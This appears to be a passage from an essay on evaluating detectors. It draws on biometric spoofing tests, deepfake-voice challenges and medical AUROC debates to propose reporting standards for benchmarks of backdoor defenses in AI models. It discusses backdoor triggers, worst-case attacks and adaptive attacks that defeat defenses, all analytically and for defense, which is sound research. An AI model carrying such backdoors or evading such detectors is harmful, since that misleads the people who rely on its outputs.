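The winner accepted more than a third of the attacks in which someone projected a face onto a flat surface. With ACER calculated from the worst type, it would have come fifth, behind IDLiveFace and all three versions of the WVU entry. (WVU's worst figure is itself shaky, since it rests on 13 errors in 90 pictures of bobblehead dolls.)

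That does not make the winner a bad detector. It rejected one genuine image in 75, while IDLiveFace rejected more than one in ten. Every entry had to use a threshold of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so some of the difference may only reflect how strictly each team set its scores. Comparing the detectors themselves would require holding one of the two error rates equal across them.

Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, recommends this. Christoph Busch, who convenes the ISO/IEC working group responsible for the standard, advises against both the half total error rate and the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. Anyone who wants a single figure can report the BPCER at a fixed APCER. "BPCER20" is the share of genuine users rejected when one attack in 20 gets through, and "BPCER100"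 is the share when one in 100 does. If the APCER is that of the most successful species, the figure gives a full ranking without averaging over attacks, thresholds or goals, although someone still has to choose the APCER at which to report it.

### A composite in the new edition

Despite the move away from ACER, the 2023 edition introduced a composite of its own. Thieme (2022), in *Update on ISO/IEC 30107 Series Presentation Attack Detection Standards*, describes it as the main addition. It applies to a whole system, which includes both the attack detector and the matcher that compares the user with the stored record:

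RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the whole system accepts. FRR, the false reject rate, is the share of genuine users it rejects. RIAPAR, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the sum of IAPAR and FRR at a fixed threshold.

Adding them serves the same purpose as combining ASR and accuracy. A system that rejected everybody would have a perfect IAPAR of 0%, but its RIAPAR would be 100%.

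Like DER, RIAPAR lets a fall in one error rate offset an equal rise in the other. But IAPAR covers a single species, so RIAPAR does not average one successful kind of mask with many unsuccessful photographs. The standard also defines both components as separate metrics, and a tester can report them beside the sum.

### NIST's results by attack type

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The algorithms used only finished pictures and videos, without special sensors or instructions to the user to blink or turn. The test used about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attacks of nine types. Some attacks were attempts to impersonate someone, and others to avoid recognition.

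For each attack type, the report gives the share of attacks missed when the detector flags 1% of genuine images, and the share of genuine images flagged when the detector misses 1% of attacks. It gives no overall score. Ngan and colleagues suggest using the first figure for automated border gates, where nearly everyone is honest and queues are a problem, and the second for access to bank accounts.

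The table shows the impersonation results for one algorithm, idrnd-001, which was first or joint first against photographs.

| Attack type | Attack images | Missed by idrnd-001 | Missed by the best algorithm | Genuine images idrnd-001 must flag to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% | 0% | 1.2% |
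| Type 1 | 1,119 | 10% | 7% | 8.2% |
| Type 4 | 619 | 42% | 13% | 39.5% |
| Type 7 | 4,573 | 42% | 1.2% | 35.6% |

Across all attack images, idrnd-001 missed about 25%. That average is high mainly because nearly half of the images were of Type 7. It would be 16% if each type counted equally. Neither average shows that idrnd-001 stops virtually every photograph but misses two in five attacks of two other types. The best algorithm against Types 4 and 7, cyberlink-002, did not make the top ten against ordinary photos and screens.

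Small changes to an attack can also make it harder to detect. In the ordinary photo attacks, the picture usually shows the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in to remove these clues, error rates rose for every algorithm. The algorithm alice-001 had missed none of the ordinary photo attacks, but it fell out of the top ten on the zoomed-in ones, where the lowest-ranked algorithms in the top ten missed 6%.

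Each row of the last column uses a different threshold. To catch 99% of every attack type in the table with idrnd-001, a bank would need the strictest of the six thresholds, which would reject 39.5% of genuine images. The column of missed attacks uses the same threshold in every row, because it is set on the same genuine images.

NIST withheld the names of Types 1, 4 and 7 because Ngan and colleagues wanted developers to build detectors that work against unknown attacks, rather than tune them to the test. They later named the types that several developers could already detect. All the attacks have been described publicly, so developers could have prepared for them. But a bank that reads the report cannot tell whether its own customers' accounts are likely to face Type 4 attacks.

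### Fixing one error rate and reporting the other

Testers of face matching have long fixed one error rate and reported the other. Face matching software checks whether two pictures show the same person, and it can make a false match, which lets an impostor in, or a miss, which turns away the right person. NIST reports miss rates at false-match rates as low as one in a million. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a false-match rate of one in 10,000 when it tested systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that nine of the 16 systems missed fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at that rate.

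Testers can measure such low rates because they can compare each person's picture with everyone else's. DHS recruited 1,633 volunteers and made more than 500,000 comparisons between different people, so a false-match rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 50 errors. These comparisons are not independent, since each face appears in many of them. A presentation-attack detector, like a backdoor-trigger detector, produces only one result for each genuine picture. NIST's 21,000 genuine images would produce about 210 false alarms at a BPCER of 1% but only about two at 0.01%.

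Even a very low false-match rate is an average over impostors. In the DHS test, impostors who matched their victim's demographic group were ten times as successful as random ones. If a matcher accepts one random impostor in 10,000, an impostor who chooses a victim from their own demographic group may succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

Face-matching testers hold the security error rate fixed, whereas privacy researchers who report TPR at a low FPR hold the false alarm rate fixed. The choice depends on which error the user has a firm limit for. NIST reports both, which is sensible when users differ.

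Biometric testers also publish detection error trade-off (DET) curves, which plot the miss rate against the false-alarm rate. A DET curve contains the same information as an ROC curve, but its axes give more room to low error rates. Some testers use logarithmic axes. Speech researchers generally space the axes according to the normal distribution, which turns the binormal detectors described earlier into straight lines:

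Φ⁻¹(miss rate) = −a − b × Φ⁻¹(FPR)

The slope is −b, so the three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 would appear as lines of different steepness, and a reader could see at once where they cross.

NIST adopted a cost function for speaker recognition that has the same form as the one used to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. It multiplies each error rate by a weight for how serious the error is and by the share of trials in which that error is possible, then adds the two results.

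In its 2010 evaluation, NIST gave misses and false alarms equal costs but assumed that the target speaker was talking in only one trial in 1,000. A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate therefore counted 999 times as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate. The cost function is a composite, but its weights represent the cost of each error and how often the target speaker appears, so users can check them against their own situation and change them.

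### Fake voices

ASVspoof is a series of challenges on detecting synthetic and manipulated speech that could fool a speaker recognition system. Researchers often summarise results on its data with the equal error rate (EER), pooled over all attacks.

*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector with a pooled EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, whose evaluation set has sixteen attack types. The EER was 0.48% for the easiest attack, A29, and 7.74% for the hardest, A28. The paper concludes that developers should concentrate on the hard attacks rather than on their place in the rankings. Audio compression made much less difference, with EERs between 2.88% and 4.48%. Changing the test data made more difference than compression, with an EER of 0.03% on another collection, SpoofCeleb.

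A28's EER of 7.74% understates how often the attack would succeed. Each attack's EER is measured at its own threshold, and A28's threshold is strict enough to reject 7.74% of genuine voices. The pooled threshold is more lenient, rejecting 3.60% of genuine voices, so at least 7.74% of the A28 recordings would pass it, and probably more.

Pooled error rates have fallen quickly. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, less than an eighteenth of the lowest in the original challenge, where some contestants could train only on the official data. If the sixteen attacks were equally common, a detector that accepted 0.14% of fakes overall could accept at most 2.2% of any one attack, while a detector that accepted 3.60% overall could accept up to 58%. A pooled rate can therefore rule out a serious failure on any attack in the suite, provided that the rate is close to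 zero and no attack makes up too small a share of the test.

The official measure for ASVspoof 5 is a cost function like NIST's. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) reports that the function assumes 5% of traffic is fake and penalizes accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine voice. The weights on the two error rates are therefore 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for accepted fakes and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for rejected genuine voices, so the second rate counts nearly twice as much. Readers used to backdoor papers may misread the error names, because here a "miss" is a rejected genuine voice and a "false alarm" is an accepted fake.

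In *Unmasking Deepfakes*, the model with the lowest cost, 0.117, had an EER of 5.44%, which was not among the ten lowest. Another model had an EER of 4.17% and a cost of 0.119. The two measures probably rank the models differently because the models' error curves cross, so a different model is ahead at the threshold where each measure is taken. The paper suggests that the cost favours better-calibrated models, but calibration can't be the reason, because the reported cost is the minimum over all thresholds and does not depend on it.

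Taking the minimum cost over thresholds also makes a detector look better, as choosing the threshold with the best DER does in backdoor tests. ASVspoof 5 has a second version of the cost that uses a threshold fixed in advance, which is closer to what a user would experience. For *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, the minimum cost was 0.00361 and the fixed-threshold cost was 0.00644. Both are tiny, but the second is 78% higher.

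### Attack potential and the choice of species

Attack potential grades attackers by their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. Anyone can print a photograph, while a custom silicone mask cost more than $3,000 in a 2018 example from Busch. A system that stops every photograph and half of the masks may be good enough for a gym but not for a bank vault. Reporting the worst species at each grade makes the difference between photographs and masks visible. The idea comes from Common Criteria, a framework for evaluating the security of IT products. The companion standard ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020) includes examples of how to calculate the grade.

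ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report but does not define what counts as a pass. Certification programmes and laboratories set their own levels, so a claim that a product has "passed Level 2" is hard to interpret without the name of the programme. These levels can also change. According to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), one version of this industry programme set limits of 15% and 7% on accepted attacks for its two levels. Later versions raised the number of species in the middle class of attacks from six to eight, replaced the lower level with a new framework and added deepfake videos to the tests.

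In its tests, DHS sets separate limits for false alarms and accepted attacks, so a detector can't offset missed attacks with few false alarms, as it could in an average. In results from March 2026, eight of 12 passive face detectors, which need no action from the user, kept false alarms within the limit, but only one did so for accepted attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. A detector from the company Aware failed even though it stopped every attack in the most elaborate class, as Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports, so it must have accepted too many of the simpler attacks. In an earlier round, DHS also recorded each detector's highest APCER across attack species and smartphones, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS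 evaluation*. One detector in that round erred on 88% of attacks with screens and printed photos, while the median was 2%.

Even the worst-case rate across species depends on which species the tester tried and how well the tester made the fakes. ISO/IEC warn that an APCER above zero proves only that an attack can succeed. Another laboratory with more skill or better materials might get a higher rate, and a tester can often raise the rate with practice. They therefore recommend assuming that attackers will use the best fakes they can make.

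Physical tests are also small. The only complete hardware system in the LivDet-Face competition, from Dermalog, had an ACER of 3.1% on 80 attacks and 33 genuine presentations. It accepted all 33 genuine presentations, but its true BPCER could still be as high as 9%. It also stopped all five silicone masks, but with so few, the true APCER for that species could be as high as 45%. All five of its errors involved rigid 3D masks, including three of the ten high-quality ones. The system relies on a thermal camera. Igene and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to masks that had been warmed to body temperature, so a laboratory that tested the same masks cold might have reported no errors.

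## What has medicine learned about judging a test by one number?

Medicine took the ROC curve from signal detection theory, and the area under it became the predominant measure in radiology. In a typical study, several radiologists rate the same scans on a scale from 0 (definitely no disease) to 100 (definitely disease). Researchers treat each rating as a possible threshold and calculate the area under the resulting curve. (Medical papers call the TPR "sensitivity" and 1 − FPR "specificity".)

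### Why critics came to doubt AUROC

Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, describe the trouble they had with AUROC when testing software that helps radiologists find polyps in the colon. They had to use it as the main outcome because they were seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 107 patients, 60 had polyps.

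Without the software, the median radiologist wrongly reported polyps in only two patients. Because false alarms were rare, all the measured points lay near the left edge of the plot, and the researchers had to extend the curve across the rest of it by statistical fitting. Most of the area under the curve came from a region with no data, at thresholds nobody would use, and its size depended on the fitting method. For half of the radiologists, the standard methods could not fit a curve.

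Halligan and colleagues also object that AUROC does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. A missed bowel cancer can kill, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy. In one study they cite, patients and health professionals would accept 2,250 false positives to find one more bowel cancer. In another, women would accept 500 to find one more breast cancer. Software that found more cancers but raised more false alarms could leave AUROC unchanged, so a regulator who looked only at AUROC might reject software that patients wanted.

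The problem persists with newer systems. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* compared general-purpose AI models on chest X-rays. GPT-5.4 had the best AUROC, but its TPR was too low for it to be a good detector on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught most of the positive cases but also raised many false alarms.

### The defence

AUROC's defenders reply that it measures a property of the test, while the best threshold depends on the setting. Halligan and colleagues accept this for the early stages of research, before anyone knows how doctors will use a test. But they point out that most radiology studies come later, when the use is clear.

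Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend AUROC more firmly in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They judged 32 measures and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, it is a clear measure of one property, how well the scores separate people with a disease from people without it. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

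They criticise some of the alternatives more strongly. Choosing the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR treats both errors as equally important, which they say is almost never right in medicine. (For an accurate model and an attack that always works, this threshold also gives the highest DER.) They also reject partial AUROC, because a requirement such as finding at least 90% of cancers can imply very different trade-offs depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the test raises.

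The same objection applies to reporting the TPR only at an FPR of 0.1%. But someone who has the TPR and FPR at several thresholds can combine them with their own base rate and the harm each kind of error would cause, which they can't do with an AUROC alone.

### The collapsed lungs that a model missed

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model was built from a public collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Its AUROC was 0.87, in line with published results.

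A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. The researchers labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the cases with a collapsed lung had one. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without.

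The model had apparently learned to recognise the tube, much as a backdoored classifier learns to recognise a patch. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk and whom a hospital would most want to find.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a category contains subgroups that nobody labelled and on which a model performs differently. They found it in two other sets of X-rays:

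| Task | Overall | Easier subgroup | Harder subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.94, with a chest drain | 0.77, without one |
| Abnormal bones and joints (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.98, with metal hardware | 0.76, degenerative disease |
| Hip fracture (TPR) | 98.1% | 100%, moderately displaced | 90.0%, subtle |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. The researchers thought the poor result on degenerative joint disease was unlikely to harm anyone, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. The hip-fracture model had an overall AUROC of 0.994, so few people would have a reason to look for a weakness. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle.

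The paper describes three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list them in advance, but will miss any they don't think of. Reviewers can inspect the errors for patterns, but may overlook a rare one. A program can also group cases that the model represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. This last approach worked for the collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in a low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group. It failed for metal hardware in the bone X-rays, where the two shares were 26% and 29%.

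Finding unknown subgroups is an open problem. Researchers have developed ways to train a model for its worst subgroup, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these usually assume the subgroups are at least roughly known. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that splitting results by recorded attributes such as age or sex misses failures caused by differences in the images themselves. Clustering may miss them too, because training encourages a network to discard those differences. Backdoor researchers have an easier task because they plant the triggers and can label every attack. When they publish only an average, they discard labels that medical researchers would have to work hard to get.

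### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

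Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital, where its AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a TPR of 33%, an FPR of 17% and a precision of 12% at the threshold the hospital used. The model raised alerts for about 7,000 patients, of whom about 840 had sepsis, and it missed about 1,700 others with sepsis. Most of the 840 received timely antibiotics anyway, so the alerts could have helped only about 180 of them.

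Much of the gap in AUROC came from different definitions of a correct prediction. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis partly from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded the model's scores from after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

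Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUROC.

(Even the AUROC itself is easy to misread. The university's announcement described 0.63 as sorting patients correctly "63% of the time", but that is the share of pairs in the right order, not the share of patients classified correctly. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, show that AUROC overstates the second figure, even at the best threshold for two groups of equal size. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.63 corresponds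 to about 59%.)

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It beat the first version everywhere. For most of the comparison, the researchers set a threshold in each system that caught 60% of cases:

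| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 43 |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. In the last column, every score above the threshold is an alert, and an alert is correct only if sepsis began within four hours. A nurse in Michigan would have had to handle 69 such alerts for each correct one, although hospitals can silence repeats. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 organisations were using the second version and that more than 100 were still using the first.

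Scoring every prediction instead of each patient can greatly change a test's measured performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

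Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by hospital stay overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, the usual method takes the highest score in the hours just before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The prediction-level result has a weakness too, because it depends on the chosen time window. Both AUROCs are calculated correctly, but the prediction-level one is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts will experience.

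### Obvious cases make a test look good

Spectrum bias arises when the cases in a study are easier to tell apart than those seen in practice. The sick patients may be very sick, like those whose collapsed lungs had drains, or the healthy ones may be obviously healthy.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train it. But 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

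A simplified calculation shows how easy cases can produce such a difference. Suppose a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than 75% of seriously ill patients without it, and a higher score than 95% of people who are well enough to go home. If 70% of the patients without sepsis go home, the AUROC is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.89. Adding more patients with minor injuries would raise the AUROC further without improving the model.

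The effect also makes hospitals hard to compare. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Those hospitals probably had fewer easy cases.

Backdoor benchmarks can be too easy in both ways. A conspicuous trigger that works almost every time, like those in the April 2024 TrojAI round, resembles an advanced tumour. Clean cases can also be too easy, because ordinary photographs and routine prompts seldom look like attacks. On a benchmark with obvious triggers and routine clean inputs, a detector would get a high AUROC even if it missed subtle triggers or flagged unusual but harmless requests.

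### Net benefit

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure that takes account of the consequences of errors. It starts from the lowest probability of disease at which treatment would be worthwhile, called the threshold probability, t. If doctors would operate on ten patients to treat one cancer, t is 10%, and they consider one needed operation to be worth nine unnecessary ones. For n patients:

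net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The result is the share of patients whom the test correctly identifies, minus a penalty for false alarms. If the costs are the same, the average cost used earlier for detectors equals the cost of a miss times (base rate − net benefit), so the test with the higher net benefit always has the lower average cost.

Van Calster and colleagues calculate the net benefit of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Among 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 malignant tumours, missed 20, and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones. Its net benefit at that threshold was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44.

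That is less impressive when compared with giving every woman advanced surgery, which has a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that policy, ADNEX would spare 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but miss 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary surgeries, sparing the 296 women is worth about as much as finding 33 cancers, so the overall gain is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers in 894 women. An AUROC of 0.91 does not show the size of that gain.

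A test can also have a higher AUROC and a lower net benefit than its rival. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Test A sorts patients into three risk groups, and test B into two:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients: high, medium, low risk | 50, 45, 5 | 60, –, 40 |
| Healthy patients: high, medium, low risk | 90, 270, 540 | 18, –, 882 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Net benefit if t is 20% | 0.0275 | 0.0555 |
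| Net benefit if t is 5% | 0.0761 | 0.0591 |

If t is 20%, doctors should treat only the high-risk group under either test, because only 14% of A's medium-risk group is ill. Test A then finds 50 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms. At this threshold, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a case found, so A's net benefit is 0.05 − 0.09/4, or 0.0275. Test B finds 60 ill patients and raises 18 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.0555. Someone who chose A for its AUROC would get about half the net benefit.

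If t is 5%, test A's medium-risk group is also worth treating. Test A then finds 95 ill patients, and its 360 false alarms matter much less, so it becomes the better test. The ranking changes when t is about 9%.

Because people disagree about t, researchers plot net benefit over a range of values of t. This plot, called a decision curve, also includes lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the method was meant to be more informative than AUROC but less unwieldy than a full analysis of every possible outcome. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model beat both policies over the whole range.

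Decision curves can also expose a model whose probabilities are wrong. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but somewhat inaccurate probabilities, so it was not obvious which model doctors should use. Van Calster and colleagues note that inaccurate probabilities near the threshold can make a model worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

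The main difficulty is deciding how to weigh missed cases against false positives. In a later study of their polyp software, Halligan and colleagues assumed that finding one more patient with polyps was worth three false positives. The research on patients' preferences then suggested a far higher number, so they had underestimated the software's benefit. But they had stated their assumption, so a reader could replace it.

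### What the guidelines ask for, and whether researchers comply

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things together:

- AUROC
- a plot comparing predicted probabilities with what actually happened
- net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the scores of people with and without the disease

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in December 2025. The last item in its advice would be easy to add to a backdoor benchmark and would show whether a few clean inputs had very high scores.

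Two checklists cover how to report a study. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It asks for performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. STARD-AI (2025) covers the accuracy of diagnostic tests that use AI. It extends an older checklist, STARD, which asks researchers to say whether they chose their thresholds in advance and how severe the disease was in their patients. These items address after-the-fact thresholds and spectrum bias, respectively.

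The evidence on whether checklists change practice is mixed. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, report evidence that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know about them. But *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* found that reporting in cancer research still needed to improve years after the original TRIPOD checklist. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology*, most AI-based clinical studies of the past decade did not adequately follow the relevant guidelines.

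Poor compliance suggests that publishing a checklist is not enough, although reporting might have been worse without the checklists. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI may put researchers off because of its length, and that its effect will depend on whether journals and regulators adopt it. Benchmark organisers have an advantage, because they can have their software calculate the extra results for every entry.

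### Diseases do not study the test

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients while its predictions remain accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated, and the prediction will appear correct.

But a disease, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to the test. Collapsed lungs without chest drains will not become more common because a model misses them, so a hospital that learns of the weakness can count these patients and weigh the harm.

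Hospitals can also measure base rates, although the result depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and found rates between 1.2% and 2.9%. A company that deploys an AI model may not know how often backdoor attacks occur, even to within a factor of 100.

Net benefit is therefore less reliable for a backdoor detector than for a medical test. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and a detector has an FPR of 1%. If it catches 95% of attacks, as it did on a benchmark, its net benefit is 0.0085. If attackers switch to a trigger it catches only 5% of the time, its net benefit falls to −0.0005, which is slightly worse than having no detector.

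## What should a defense benchmark report?

Benchmark organisers cannot know how often users will face attacks, how much a false alarm will harm them, or which trigger an attacker will choose, but they can publish the error rates that users need for their own calculations. The eight items in the table are a proposal based on evidence from backdoor research and neighbouring fields. No standards body has adopted them.

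| What to report | Failure it exposes | Where the practice comes from | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR and clean accuracy, before and after the defense | A defense that wrecks the model or leaves the attack working | BackdoorBench | None |
| A result for every attack, naming the worst | An attack that passes untouched | Biometrics | Space |
| TPR at two or three fixed FPRs, with thresholds from clean data only | A detector that is useless at a tolerable FPR, or a threshold nobody could have chosen in advance | Privacy research | Some clean data held back |
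| ROC curves with a logarithmic FPR axis | Curves that cross at low FPRs | Privacy research | None |
| Confidence intervals and the number of clean cases | A low FPR that rests on too few cases | Medicine | None to calculate, more cases to narrow |
| Results on models without a backdoor | A defense that damages clean models | A minority of backdoor papers | A few extra runs |
| One adaptive attack, with its budget | A defense that fails once the attacker knows it | Research on adversarial examples | Days or weeks of skilled work |
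| Expected alarms at a stated base rate | A low-sounding FPR that swamps the people who answer alarms | Intrusion detection | None |

### Attacks and accuracy

Overall clean accuracy can hide damage to one class. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a defense that lowers accuracy only on airplanes, by 20 points, lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) points to evidence that making a model unlearn a backdoor can disproportionately harm the class the attacker targeted. Researchers usually report only overall accuracy, so a benchmark should also report clean accuracy on the target class.

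Each result also needs a description of the attack. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* recommends stating the threat model (what the attacker knows and controls) and the poisoning rate next to ASR and clean accuracy. Two of the defenses Abad and colleagues tested swapped ranks when the poisoning rate rose, so a result without a rate is hard to use. Naming the worst attack lets users judge whether the attackers they worry about could carry it out, as reporting APCER by attack type does in biometrics.

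### Thresholds and false alarms

FPRs of 1% and 0.1% are a reasonable choice for detectors that screen inputs. For detectors that screen whole models, 10% and 1% would be better, because buyers can tolerate more false alarms and few tests include enough clean models to measure lower rates. The organisers should fix these rates before anyone submits a detector, or developers could pick the rate that makes their own detector look best. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends pre-registration for a similar reason, since researchers who decide beforehand what to report cannot select the best results afterwards.

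The threshold for each FPR should be set on clean data kept out of the test. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) sets thresholds the same way for every detector, then compares the detectors at a target FPR and by AUROC. It also checks how consistent they are on the test set. A backdoor benchmark could do the same by reporting each threshold's actual FPR beside its target.

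Test labels can improve the choice of threshold and also the choice of which version of a detector, among those saved during training, to test. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines this second choice for 12 detectors of anomalous graphs (networks of linked points), all taken from an existing benchmark. All 12 scored better on AUPRC and FPR@95 when researchers chose the version using test labels than when they used only normal data. The differences between detectors also looked more certain. A test of whether all 12 performed equally well gave a p-value of 0.0003 with the test labels, 0.027 with normal data, and 0.068 under another rule that used no labels.

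### How certain the figures are

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all AI evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

However, overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether detectors differ. Suppose two detectors catch 870 and 830 of 1,000 attacks. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points, so the first detector is probably better. A benchmark that ranks detectors should therefore give intervals for the differences between neighbouring entries. If a detector raised no false alarms on 300 clean inputs, the benchmark should use the 3/n rule and report a rate of "at most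 1%" rather than "0%".

These intervals cover only random variation in the choice of test inputs. Training also varies randomly, and Abad and colleagues found that this could change the ASR noticeably. Measuring that effect takes repeated training runs, and they recommend reporting the average and spread of the ASR across runs.

### Clean models and informed attackers

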